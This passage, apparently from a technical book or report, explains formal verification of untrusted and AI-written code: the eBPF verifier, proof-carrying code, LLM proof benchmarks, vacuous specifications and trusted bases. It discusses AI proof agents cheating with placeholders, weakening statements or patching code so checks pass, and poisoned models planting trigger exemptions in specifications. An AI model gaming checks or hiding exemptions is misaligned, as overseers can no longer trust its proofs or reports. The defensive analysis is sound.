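With BCF, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected, so most of these rejections were false alarms that a solver could resolve. The online collection contained about 1,500 files, but Sun said that many came from the same source code compiled in different ways, and that 512 remained after removing duplicates. Because the collection included only rejected programs, the result doesn't show how often the verifier rejects safe programs in general.

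This arrangement shifts much of the trust to the proof checker. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it when they tried to formalise it. For some steps, the checker accepted whatever conclusion the proof stated. One rule was correct for ordinary whole numbers but wrong for machine arithmetic, where 64 × 2 in signed eight-bit arithmetic gives −128. Using that rule, they built a 13-step proof that "refutes" any condition, and a kernel with BCF's checker accepted forged proofs. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid refutations. It rejects the forgeries and gives the same verdict as the old checker on all 1,588 files. The guarantee still depends on the C compiler and on the verifier generating the right condition.

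BCF keeps the existing verifier and helps it where it fails. Two other proposals would replace more of it. *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues) has programmers annotate their code so that a tool outside the kernel can verify it. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes sending the kernel an invariant for each loop. The kernel would only check the invariant and confirm that it guarantees that every memory access is safe, without repeating the loop. Fink's prototype handles only a subset of eBPF programs so far.

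### How to word the results

The results in this section differ in all five parts of a claim, though "verified" could describe any of them.

| | Bounded check of the counting compressor | K-induction on the resetting compressor | A pass from the eBPF verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Writes no second file | Writes no second file | Uses memory safely and finishes |
| Programs | This one | This one | Every program it accepts |
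| Inputs and steps | Any files, first 1,000 calls | Any files, any number of calls | Any input, the whole run |
| Error allowed | None | None | No unsafe passes, but false alarms |
| Trusted base | Solver, translation into logic | Solver, translation into logic | Verifier, compiler to machine code, kernel functions the program calls |

In a sentence, the first result is: "If the solver and the translation into logic are correct, this compressor writes no second file in its first 1,000 calls after a fresh start, whatever files it receives." That is true. Without the words "in its first 1,000 calls after a fresh start", it is false, because the compressor writes a second file on call 1,001. In symbols, the solver established the first of these statements and the shortened sentence asserts the second:

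for every i ≤ 1000, not Bad(sᵢ)

for every i, not Bad(sᵢ).

Smaller errors in wording do the same damage. "No second file in any 1,000 consecutive calls" overstates the result, because it also covers calls 2 to 1,001, and the check stopped at call 1,000. A customer who reads it might see no need to restart the server or check anything, and would be wrong on the second day of a busy server. From the accurate version, the customer could work out a precaution. If restarting the server resets the counter to 0, a restart after every 1,000 calls keeps the compressor within the range the check covered.

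The eBPF verifier rejects any program whose safety it cannot establish within its limits, so a rejected program may still be safe. Passing the verifier establishes only memory safety and termination. According to the kernel documentation, tracing programs, which only the administrator can load, may read arbitrary memory through a function that the kernel provides. A tracing program that collects passwords can therefore meet the verifier's definition of safety.

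## Programs delivered with a proof

The Linux verifier rejects many safe programs because it can't prove they are safe, even though their authors often know why they are. In 1996, George Necula and Peter Lee introduced *proof-carrying code*, in which the author writes that reason as a formal proof and delivers it with the program. The recipient then only has to check the proof. BCF applies a limited form of this method.

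Necula and Lee started with packet filters, which select network traffic and later evolved into eBPF. They wrote several filters by hand in assembly language and attached a proof to each. The kernel took one to three milliseconds to check a proof and could then run the filter at full speed without monitoring it. Necula developed the general method in a 1997 paper.

### From a policy to a checked proof

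The exchange between recipient and author has four steps:

1. The recipient publishes a policy, which gives a condition that must hold before each dangerous operation.
2. The author supplies the program, an invariant for each loop, and a proof.
3. The recipient's own tool goes through the program and derives a formula, the *verification condition*. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
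4. The recipient checks that the proof is valid and proves exactly this formula. If it does, the program may run.

For OneOutput, the policy could be that a program may open a file for writing only if the file's name equals *out*, the name the user chose. Take the harmless compressor whose call counter c resets to 0 after 1,000, and which has an old branch that would write to a log file if c ever equalled 1,005. The author supplies the invariant 0 ≤ c ≤ 1000. Write next(c) for the counter's value after one more call. The recipient's tool then derives these conditions:

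- 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 1000 (the invariant holds at the start);
- if 0 ≤ c ≤ 1000, then 0 ≤ next(c) ≤ 1000 (every call preserves it);
- out = out (the normal write is allowed);
- if 0 ≤ c ≤ 1000 and c = 1005, then "log" = out (so is the write in the old branch).

The last condition is true because no c satisfies both of its assumptions. The author provides the invariant, which an abstract interpreter would have had to discover. The recipient doesn't need to trust the author about it. If the author had claimed that c is always 0, the second condition would be false, because the first call changes c to 1.

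Now suppose the compressor hashes every eight bytes of the input and writes a second file when the result equals a stored value h. One of the conditions becomes

for every eight bytes b, if hash(b) = h, then "second" = out.

This is false if any eight bytes hash to h, because the user may have chosen another name for the output file. The author can't prove a false statement, so hiding the trigger doesn't help him any more than it does against a sound analysis.

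Recipients must derive the formula themselves, since otherwise a malicious author could attach a valid proof of something irrelevant. This also means it doesn't matter who handled the program on the way. If someone swaps the program for another one, the tool derives a new formula, and the old proof will pass only if it also proves that the new program obeys the policy. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) divide the work similarly in AGORA, a service for checking compiled programs, where untrusted parties supply the assertions about a program and a smaller set of trusted validators checks them.

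### Why searching is hard and checking is easy

A formal proof is a finite list of steps, so checking it always finishes, and the time this takes depends on the proof's length. Rice's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the checker receives a proof along with the program.

Only the author has to deal with the undecidability. He could go through all possible proofs, shortest first, and would eventually find one if it existed. If none existed, he would search forever and might never learn that there was none. An author who understands his program doesn't search blindly, but some harmless programs have no proof in a given formal system, and many more have proofs that nobody has had the time or skill to write. A missing proof therefore doesn't show that the program violates the policy, let alone that its author meant harm. The recipient can still refuse the program, as he would refuse one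 that the Linux verifier rejects.

For most of its history, proof-carrying code was limited to simple properties that a compiler could prove automatically, because writing other proofs took too much work. Language models reduce that work. The method also suits an untrusted model well, because no step depends on the honesty of the code's author. The customer doesn't need to know whether someone poisoned the model's training data or tampered with the service that delivers its answers.

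### A prototype from 2024

Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford (2024), in *Vision Paper*, proposed this arrangement for code completions, the pieces of code that a model suggests to a programmer. In one of their examples of what can go wrong, a function that GitHub Copilot completed in 2023 returned the user's private encryption key instead of the public one.

The system's users are not experts in logic, so each user picks a safety property from a fixed list, such as "no file path contains `..`". Programs can access files only through a small set of functions, and the property becomes a precondition on each one. The model writes its code in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and must prove that the precondition holds at every call. If the proof fails, the system returns the error messages to the model, which gets at most five attempts.

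In the case study, GPT-4 had to append a file name to the path `/home/user/documents/`. Its Python version accepted names like `../../etc/passwd`, which lead out of the directory. Its Dafny version passed the verifier on the first attempt and cost about 11 cents. This was a single small task, and Kamran and colleagues translated the safety properties into preconditions by hand.

GPT-4 met the conditions by adding preconditions to its own function, so the function is safe only if its callers never pass a dangerous name. The verifier checks that callers written in Dafny meet this requirement, but a caller in another language can ignore it. A model could also write preconditions that contradict each other. No call could then satisfy them, and the verifier would accept any code inside the function. Kamran and colleagues checked for this by adding the claim "false" to the function's body, which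 the verifier can prove only if nothing can reach that claim.

### How often models succeed

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, measured how well general-purpose models of the time could write a program and its proof from a formal specification. They collected 12,504 specifications in three languages. A typical task gives the model a function that converts a list of bits into a number, and asks for a program *add* such that

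number(add(v, w)) = number(v) + number(w).

The models usually had five attempts at each task, and saw the verifier's error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 27% of tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 82% in Dafny. Dafny and Verus pass most of the logical work to an automatic solver, while a Lean author has to guide the proof in more detail. But the gap also partly reflects the choice of problems, because most of the Lean tasks came from a collection with no counterpart in the other two languages.

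Some of the models' answers contained cheats, so Bursuc and colleagues searched the answers for known tricks, such as Lean's `sorry`, a placeholder that lets an author skip a proof. They also found a few specifications so weak that a trivial program satisfied them.

Success rates like these affect how a customer should interpret a missing proof. Suppose honest authors deliver a valid proof 27% of the time and malicious ones never can. A missing proof then multiplies the odds of malice by 1/0.73, or about 1.4, which is very weak evidence. If honest authors succeeded 96% of the time, the factor would be 25. Even then, if one program in 10,000 were malicious, only about one in 400 programs without a proof would be malicious.

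The figure of 96% is plausible. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, Bursuc and colleagues found the best results had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. Larger proofs still needed supervision at that time. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes Anthropic's agent Claude Code completing many complex proof steps by itself, with a human expert as its "project manager".

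In 2026 the work moved from exercises to software that people use. In May, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) described proofs about production cryptographic code. The pipeline translates the code from Rust into Lean, and two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, help prove that the result matches a mathematical definition of the algorithm. The proof is about the Lean version, so the translation is part of the trusted base.

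*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (September 2026) avoids relying on a translation or a compiler. In it, AI agents proved theorems about the actual bytes of the compiled kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system, and found 11 bugs in the process. The theorems cover safety properties, such as that the kernel doesn't crash, but not liveness. They also don't cover noninterference, so a kernel that secretly passed one process's data to another could satisfy them.

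### The proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the start-up Theorem. The project reused existing tests, so nobody had to write a specification for any of the libraries.

The tests come from OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. Each library in it has at least one *fuzz harness*, a short program that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and uses it to call the library. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

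1. It compiled the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a simple instruction set. For C and C++ code, the compiler added checks that make the program crash on an invalid memory access or other undefined behaviour.
2. It combined this program with a formal model of the processor and of a Linux process, and automatically generated the statement that the program never crashes.
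3. A Claude agent wrote a proof of the statement in Rocq, the proof language formerly called Coq, and Rocq's kernel checked it.

The full property is that, within the limits of the model, the program finishes normally on every input smaller than 64 MB, with no memory errors or failed assertions, whatever the operating system returns and wherever it places the program in memory. This includes a liveness property, because the program has to finish. Some harnesses also contain checks, such as compressing the input, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. A failed check counts as a crash, so the theorem then covers the round trip too.

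The project did this for 239 entry points, each with its own harness, across the 123 libraries. A typical proof has about 600,000 lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives a total of about 180 million lines, while Keles's *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (2026) mentions a billion. At 600,000 lines per entry point, the total would be about 143 million, which is closer to OpenNET's figure. The guarantee doesn't depend on the total, because nobody needs to read the proofs.

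Many of the libraries crashed on some input, which made the original theorem false. The agents found hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML library, and some bugs that occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers rarely try. When an agent found a bug, it patched the library, and the system generated a new theorem for the patched version. An agent could have exploited this by changing the program so that it trivially never crashed. To discourage that, the project penalised patches, rewarded agents for proving which inputs a patch affected, and audited every change. The proof for a patched library covers only the patched version, so people who run the original have no guarantee until they install the fix.

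The model behind the theorems covers only single-threaded programs with all their code in one file. Real programs often run several threads and load their libraries separately at startup. Anthropic and Theorem also acknowledge that most people run these libraries on processors other than the one modeled. The trusted base contains the harness, the models of the processor and Linux, Rocq's kernel, and the machine that runs the kernel. It doesn't include the compiler, because the proof is about the compiled program. But a customer who compiles the same source code for another processor gets a different program and has to trust the compiler.

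### One call where customers make many

Lim and colleagues object to using fuzz harnesses as specifications. Their example is a small library with functions to open, read and close a data stream. A caller can read the stream in several pieces, and the library should stop at the end of the data, but it mistakenly compares the length of each request with the length of the whole stream instead of the part that remains.

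Suppose the stream is 64 bytes long and a customer reads 40 bytes, then requests another 40. Only 24 bytes remain, but the library compares the request with the stream's full length, so it allows the read and copies 16 bytes from beyond the end. The library's fuzz harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. The comparison is correct for a single read, so the theorem about the harness is true and an agent could prove it, even though the library has a serious bug.

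Lim and colleagues examined 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs were public. On average, the harnesses called 22.1% of the functions that a library offers its users. The figure was 58% for zlib and 6.5% for the popular cJSON library. These percentages count only functions that a harness calls directly, so the proofs cover somewhat more code than the percentages indicate. However, a harness can call every function and still use them in only one order.

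The researchers propose replacing fuzz harnesses with *verification harnesses*, which treat the input as a list of instructions: open, read this many bytes, read again, close. Every input produces a legal sequence of calls, and the harness is meant to allow every legal sequence, so a proof about it would cover every user who follows the library's rules. An agent extracts those rules from the code and documentation, and people review them. The new harnesses call 89.3% of the functions on average, and the researchers also found new bugs when they used them for ordinary testing.

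Lim and colleagues have published these harnesses as challenges, without proofs. The proofs will be harder because the library's state now carries over from one call to the next. An agent has to find an invariant that every function preserves, rather than follow one fixed sequence of calls. Here the invariant is that the reading position never passes the end of the data. The faulty comparison makes this invariant false, so trying to prove it would expose the bug.

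### A whole process on an x86 processor

Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is far more complicated than RISC-V's. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a Lean proof about a complete x86 program. The security firm Zellic began the project with V12 in mid-September and published the first results on 30 October. Leip believes this is the first published machine-checked proof to cover a Linux process running such a program from start to finish.

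The program includes glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Before the programmer's own code begins, glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as the simpler library in the RISC-V proofs. It also contains several versions of common routines and picks one to suit the processor. The `strcmp` routine, which compares two pieces of text, has 316 instructions in the version glibc chose on Zellic's machine and 14 in the simpler library compiled for RISC-V.

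Under the theorem, every run that reaches `main`, the function where the programmer's code starts, ends in a specified way. A run may crash or get stuck before `main`, but the theorem still restricts what it can do until then, including what it can print. Zellic's model, like Anthropic and Theorem's, handles only single-threaded programs with all their code in one file. The theorem also assumes that the processor is the same as in Zellic's test machine, that the kernel grants every request for memory, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. Leip describes one meaningful security property of one such program, not a collection of verified libraries.

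### If the author had been malicious

Suppose the author of one of the 123 libraries had planted a memory error for later use. Such an error appeals to an attacker because it looks like an honest mistake if anyone finds it. The theorem rules out any such error that the harness can reach with an input below 64 MB, even if the trigger is long or hashed. The agent trying to write the proof would get stuck at the faulty line. It could repair that line without discovering the trigger, and nobody would need to decide whether the error had been deliberate.

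A compressor that writes a second file and then finishes normally satisfies the theorem, because writing a file is not a crash. It also passes a harness that checks the round trip. The same is true of a library that leaks a password through its output or generates encryption keys an attacker can guess, unless the harness checks for that behavior. The property being proved does not rule out these behaviors, so a longer proof of the same statement would not either.

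An attacker could still use a memory error that the proof doesn't cover. He could put it in a function that the harness never calls, or make it appear only on the second read. Since a library's own developers often write its fuzz harness, he may even be able to choose what the theorem covers. He could also put the error in a section of the C source code that the compiler includes only when it builds for x86. Many libraries have such sections for good reasons, usually speed. That code is absent from the RISC-V program, so the proof doesn't apply to it.

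The agent changed the libraries as well as writing proofs about them, so it is also a possible attacker. If it were malicious, it could hide malicious code in a patch that fixes a real bug. The new theorem would rule out the patch introducing a crash that the harness can reach. A proof of which inputs the patch affects would narrow the search for other malicious behavior, but the customer would still depend on the audit to find it.

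A theorem like Zellic's could come closer to OneOutput, because its model covers the process from start to exit, and the theorem can restrict what the process does before it exits. If it restricted every file the process opens, no trigger could produce a second file under the theorem's assumptions. But the theorem assumes a particular processor, and a program can check which processor model it is running on, as glibc does when it picks a version of `strcmp`. A malicious compressor could behave correctly on the assumed processor and write a second file on any other. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't protect a customer with a different processor.

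## Stating what a program must not do

A proof rules out only the behaviour that its specification excludes. If the specification allows a harmful trace, the program can produce that trace and the proof will still be valid. Ruling out malicious behaviour therefore depends on choosing the specification well, and some kinds of harm are hard to exclude.

### Backup software and ransomware

A backup program reads all of a user's documents, writes encrypted copies, and deletes old versions to save space. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment for the key, can perform the same operations. The two differ in who authorised the operations and who holds the key. A specification that forbids encrypting documents and deleting the originals would reject much legitimate backup software, while one that allows this would accept ransomware.

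A specification can capture part of this difference. For example, the customer could require that the key in the user's key file is always enough to restore every document the program deletes. Ransomware that invents its own key and sends it to the attacker violates this requirement. But an attacker who has broken into the machine could install a verified backup program and give it his own key file. The program would satisfy its specification while locking the owner out, because "the user" in the specification is whoever supplied the key file. Because authorisation is a fact about people, a specification can refer only to something that represents it inside the machine, such as a key file or a password.

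### Four specifications for the compressor

The compressor has a much simpler job, but the customer still has to choose between several kinds of specification.

The simplest way to state what a program must not do is to list forbidden acts. OneOutput does this, as do the no-crash theorems that Anthropic announced for 123 libraries. Such a list is short, and it can apply to many programs because it doesn't depend on what each program is for. But it allows anything it doesn't mention. A compressor that always writes an empty file satisfies OneOutput, as does one that sends the customer's data over the network.

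*Functional correctness* means that the program returns the right result for every input. For the compressor, the main requirement is that decompressing its output restores the original file. This rules out any loss of data, but the compressor that writes a second file also meets the requirement. So does a program that returns its input unchanged, if the decompressor does the same. To rule that program out, the customer would have to add a requirement about size, which would need exceptions because no lossless compressor can shrink every file.

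The customer can also require correctness and add "and changes nothing else". Specialists call the added part a *frame condition*. If before(f) and after(f) are the contents of file f at the start and end of the run, the specification becomes

decompress(after(out)) = data, and

for every file f other than out, after(f) = before(f).

The second line rules out a second file that still exists when the compressor finishes, but it allows the compressor to write one, let another program read it, and delete it before then. OneOutput rules that out too. Neither refers to the network. "Nothing else" covers only what the specification's author included in the model of the machine.

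Finally, the customer can require the program to give the same output as a trusted reference program:

for every data and level, fast(data, level) = slow(data, level).

As a shortcut, De Moura recommends using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. The zlib project does this by proving an optimised version equivalent to a readable one. Equivalence requires every byte of output to match, so a better compressor that produces smaller files would also fail. An equivalent program must also reproduce any flaw in the reference program.

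The table shows what each specification does about three kinds of misbehaviour.

| | Writes a second file | Corrupts the data | Hides information in the compressed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneOutput | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Round trip | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| Round trip, and changes no other file | Excluded if the file remains at the end | Excluded | Allowed |
| Same output as a reference | Allowed, unless the comparison includes files | Excluded if the reference is correct | Excluded if the reference hides nothing |

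### Information in a permitted file

Compression formats usually allow many encodings of the same data. If a phrase occurs three times, for example, the compressor can encode the third occurrence as a reference to either the first or the second. Both decompress to the same text, so the compressor can use the choice to send one bit. In general, if a specification allows N outputs for an input, the program can send up to log₂ N bits by choosing among them. With 256 independent choices between two encodings, a compressor could send a 256-bit encryption key.

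This matters only if the compressor has access to information that the file's recipient shouldn't have, because the recipient can already read all of the compressed data. The compressor that leaked its licence key through a spare byte could leak it through the choice of encoding instead. The customer can require spare bytes to be zero, but can't forbid choosing an encoding, because the compressor has to use one.

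Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run an untrusted program without letting it pass the customer's data to the program's owner. In one of his examples, the program encodes the data in the bill, which the owner has to see. Lampson thought that restricting the form of bills could reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. He also pointed out that a program that does its job badly produces wrong outputs as evidence, while a leak usually leaves no evidence. For example, a customer who uses a compression program will eventually notice if a file doesn't decompress, but has no reason to suspect a leak if it does.

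Lampson's solution was *masking*, in which the customer determines everything the program puts into such a channel. For the bill, the owner publishes a pricing rule and the customer computes the amount from it. Requiring the compressor's output to match that of a trusted reference has the same effect, because the output then depends only on the data and the compression level. Noninterference is less strict, since it allows any encoding that doesn't depend on the secret.

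Neither approach necessarily covers what Lampson called *covert channels*, which nobody intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the speed of other programs. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and suggested limiting how much information covert channels can carry as an alternative that takes fewer resources than blocking them.

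### What "verified" meant in one set of experiments

The specifications above at least constrain the compressor. A *vacuous proof* is a valid proof of a statement too weak to be useful. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) investigated how much language models' proofs actually establish.

In Dafny, an `ensures` clause states a *postcondition*, a condition that must hold when code returns. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list. Without an `ensures` clause, the verifier still checks that the code finishes and doesn't read outside the list, but the code may return any number. A clause can also be too weak. In one of the paper's examples, the postcondition `MaxCorrect` only requires the result to be at least zero, so code that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies it.

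Vempaty and colleagues therefore separate three questions: whether the verifier accepts the program, whether its postconditions refer to a separate specification, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. To answer the second, they built a simple check that passes a program if at least one `ensures` clause uses a definition from the specification file.

They compared three pipelines, all using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7:

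- a baseline in which the model writes code directly, without a specification or proof;
- a reproduction of a 2025 pipeline by Li and colleagues, in which the model writes a program in Dafny, which the pipeline verifies and translates into Python;
- VCG, the researchers' own system, in which seven agents divide up the work, including the planning, specification, code and proof.

Emergence AI's *VCG* presents that system as a high-performance coding agent, so the researchers have an interest in how it compares.

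They ran the reproduced pipeline on three collections of short Python problems, with ten attempts at each problem:

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems | 164 | 228 | 1,055 |
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs tied to a separate specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

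On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 1,625 programs, of which only about 31 had a postcondition tied to a separate specification.

The paper doesn't show that the model gamed the verifier, although some retellings say it did. The prompt, which the researchers copied from Li and colleagues, contained an example that had no postcondition and listed the expected results in `expect` statements. Dafny assumes these statements are true during verification and checks them only when the program runs. The model wrote programs in the same format. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of verifier acceptance as a measure of quality rather than the pipeline. They consider the prompt a plausible explanation, although they didn't test its effect separately from the model's abilities. Most of the programs also worked, and 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the standard tests.

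Vempaty and colleagues caution that a missing reference to the specification file doesn't show that a proof is vacuous, so some of the other 98.1% of proofs may have been meaningful. For a program that doubles a number, `ensures r == 2 * x` is a complete postcondition, but it fails their check because it uses nothing from the specification file. A postcondition that uses a definition from that file would pass even if the definition were always true. The stronger evidence is that 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny proved properties such as termination, but no general statement about the results.

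VCG rejects any component that fails the check. In an internal audit before VCG's launch, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed. All 18,008 verified components in the study passed, but some of the programs built from them were still wrong. The researchers ran VCG on two collections of Rust problems where they could require a proof for every component. On MBPP-Rust, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On part of the VeriContest collection, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the translation from Dafny, the code that runs the tests, or the tests themselves. The study doesn't determine how often each was responsible.

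Of the 1,316 VeriContest programs that were verified and passed the hidden tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed direct checks of their specifications. One of these checks turns the postcondition into a program and tries it on right and wrong answers. The other 781 programs gave the right results in every test, but their specifications apparently often failed to capture the task, so an acceptable specification was harder to obtain than a working program.

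### When a model also writes the specification

De Moura presents a formal specification as the defence against planted flaws, because it defines "correct" independently of the AI that wrote the code. In his example, an AI rewrites a library for encrypted connections, and the specification requires that the running time not depend on the secret key. The new code contains a branch that depends on the key. The code passes every test and reviewers overlook the branch, but nobody can prove that the code meets the specification. The defence works however well the AI hides the flaw, provided that somebody included the requirement and the AI didn't write the specification.

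Models increasingly write the specification themselves. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), which describes a prototype built with Microsoft Research, warns that models left to write their own specifications tend to choose statements that rule out almost nothing. It calls this "vibe verification". *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) adds that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove.

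Researchers gave a model the deliberately wrong claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, when the right answer is 45. The model's formal version made x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Since the assumption could never be true, the false claim became provable.

That behavior probably wasn't malicious, but a poisoned model could be trained to do the same. It could write a correct postcondition for the compressor that applies only to files without the trigger. The compressor could then do anything to files that contain the trigger, and the proof would still be valid. De Moura's argument doesn't cover this case, because the specification is no longer independent of the code's author.

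A person or a different model could write the specification instead, but both make mistakes. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis that found 10% of the expert-written specifications in an earlier benchmark to be wrong, and its own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), which gives one side of a public dispute, describes a more serious case. The company Cryspen had written a formal specification of ML-KEM, a US encryption standard. According to Symbolic Software, the specification had computed a different function from the standard since its first version in August 2024, and the mismatch went unnoticed because the proof that should have compared the code with the specification was switched off.

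Large programs also need large specifications. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application. A customer who can't review all the code may not be able to review the whole specification either.

### Checks on a specification

Some bad specifications are easy to detect automatically. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Rust verifier Verus to try to prove that a specification's assumptions can never all be true, or that its postcondition is always true. If either proof succeeds, the specification is vacuous. This kind of check would catch the impossible assumption about 3^x but not the exemption for the compressor's trigger, because the compressor's specification still constrains almost every input.

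A more demanding check runs the specification on known right answers, which it should accept, and wrong answers, which it should reject. *Spec-Harness* (2026) notes that a postcondition of "true" accepts every right answer, so it would get a perfect score if the check used only right answers. *Spec-Harness* creates up to five wrong answers from each right one by altering it.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) used 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces. Its tests included inputs that contestants designed to break each other's programs. In a simplified example, the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the right answer is 1, counting from 0. A specification that only requires the chosen position to contain 20 also accepts 3, so the test shows that the specification is too weak.

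The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed all the tests for 77.8% of the problems. The other leading models did so for between 51.1% and 57.8%. Success rates fell as Agarwal and colleagues added more tests, so a small test suite would have made the specifications look better than they were. Using a language model to judge the specifications was less reliable than testing them, because the model missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

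Even a good test suite leaves many specifications in doubt. Wang and colleagues applied several checks to 13,716 model-written files. Testing against examples rejected 23.6% of the files that Verus had accepted. Of those that passed, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to a reference specification. A failed proof doesn't establish that two specifications differ, and sometimes the reference was wrong. They selected 61 of the 762 references for review and found likely defects in 36. After they restored a missing guarantee in one of these, 10 of the 11 model-written specifications that had not matched it were equivalent to it.

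Such tests give little protection against a malicious author. A tester would find the exemption for the trigger only by trying a file that contains the trigger, which is as unlikely as finding the trigger by testing the compressor. The tests also compare only a function's inputs and outputs, so they would never show that a specification fails to mention a second file.

*Mutation* can reveal that omission. The tester changes part of the program and checks whether the proof still works. If it does, the specification doesn't constrain that part. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) gets similar information without repeating the proof, by having the solver report which parts of the program it used. In one of the paper's examples, the verifier proves only that a search stays within its list. The proof doesn't use the lines that return the result, so the search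 could return anything and the proof would still work.

Mutation works well on the compressor. The round-trip proof doesn't depend on the lines that write the second file, so it still holds when the tester deletes them. This exposes the suspicious code without anyone having to find the trigger, even if the trigger is hashed. The check also flags harmless code, such as a progress bar, so a person still has to review the results.

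Tomb and Joshi's coverage check will probably miss information hidden in the choice of encoding. It counts a piece of code as covered if at least one change to that code could break the proof. The code that chooses the encoding counts as covered because some changes to it would produce a file that doesn't decompress, even though other changes would let it send a different message without breaking the proof.

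Zeng and colleagues test for this kind of freedom by checking that the specification allows only what the program does. The verifier takes an arbitrary result that satisfies the postcondition and tries to prove that it equals the program's result. Suppose a program returns the larger of a and b, but its postcondition requires only that the result is at least a. If a is 3 and b is 5, the postcondition also allows 4 or 100, so the proof fails. The round trip would fail too, because it allows many encodings.

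A malicious program can match its specification perfectly if the specification requires the malicious behavior, such as a wrong result for one particular input. To catch this, Zeng and colleagues add a step in which a model translates the specification back into ordinary language and the user confirms that it matches what they wanted. This works only if the translation includes the exception and the user notices it.

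In GitHub Next's prototype, people also decide what the program should do. The system records the team's answers to its questions in plain language, such as "Only admin accounts get admin tokens". Two reviewers must approve this record, and the system turns the parts it can formalise into a Verus specification. The reviewers don't need to know formal methods, but those who can't read the specification have to trust the translation.

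Reading the formal version isn't always practical, even for experts. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog about formalising mathematics, discusses a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considers the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

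This reasoning makes sense for a famous theorem, because a mistake in the statement may well make it false. The same blog post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zeros. It compiles, but nobody can prove it, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Leaving a requirement out of a program's specification, however, makes the statement weaker and usually easier to prove, so a successful proof is no evidence that the author remembered to forbid the second file.

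## What a checked proof still takes on trust

Suppose the customer has written the right specification for the compressor, and a proof checker has accepted the proof. The guarantee still depends on a trusted base, which for a program written and proved in Lean has six layers:

1. The proof checker must reject every invalid proof.
2. The model of the programming language or the processor must match the real one.
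3. The compiler must produce machine code that does what the proved program does.
4. The run-time library, which reserves memory and reads files on the program's behalf, must work as the proof assumes.
5. The operating system must carry out the program's requests and keep other programs out of its memory.
6. The hardware must execute instructions as its manual describes.

A proof about compiled code, like those for the 123 libraries, removes the need to trust the compiler but requires a more detailed model of the processor.

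### The model and the compiler

Some languages have no exact description to reason from. Andrews and Zhang (2026) write in *Formalizing CPython* that Python is defined in practice by the behavior of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. They had Claude agents copy CPython's functions into Lean line by line and test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. By November, 4,071 functions had also passed review by a second agent, and the accepted work covered 16% of CPython. The theorems are about the copies, so their connection to real Python depends on the copying, the review and the tests. If CPython contained a hidden trigger that the copy left out, the tests would almost certainly miss the difference.

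Lean has a similar gap on a smaller scale, because the compiled version of a function can differ from the definition that proofs use. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean displayed as checked. The problem was in a low-level function that extracts substrings, not in the kernel. Lean's next release fixed a memory error in that function and a mismatch between its definition and its compiled code.

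Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the classic attack on a compiler in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The attacker proceeds in three steps:

1. Change the compiler's source code so that whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. Add a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it inserts both changes.
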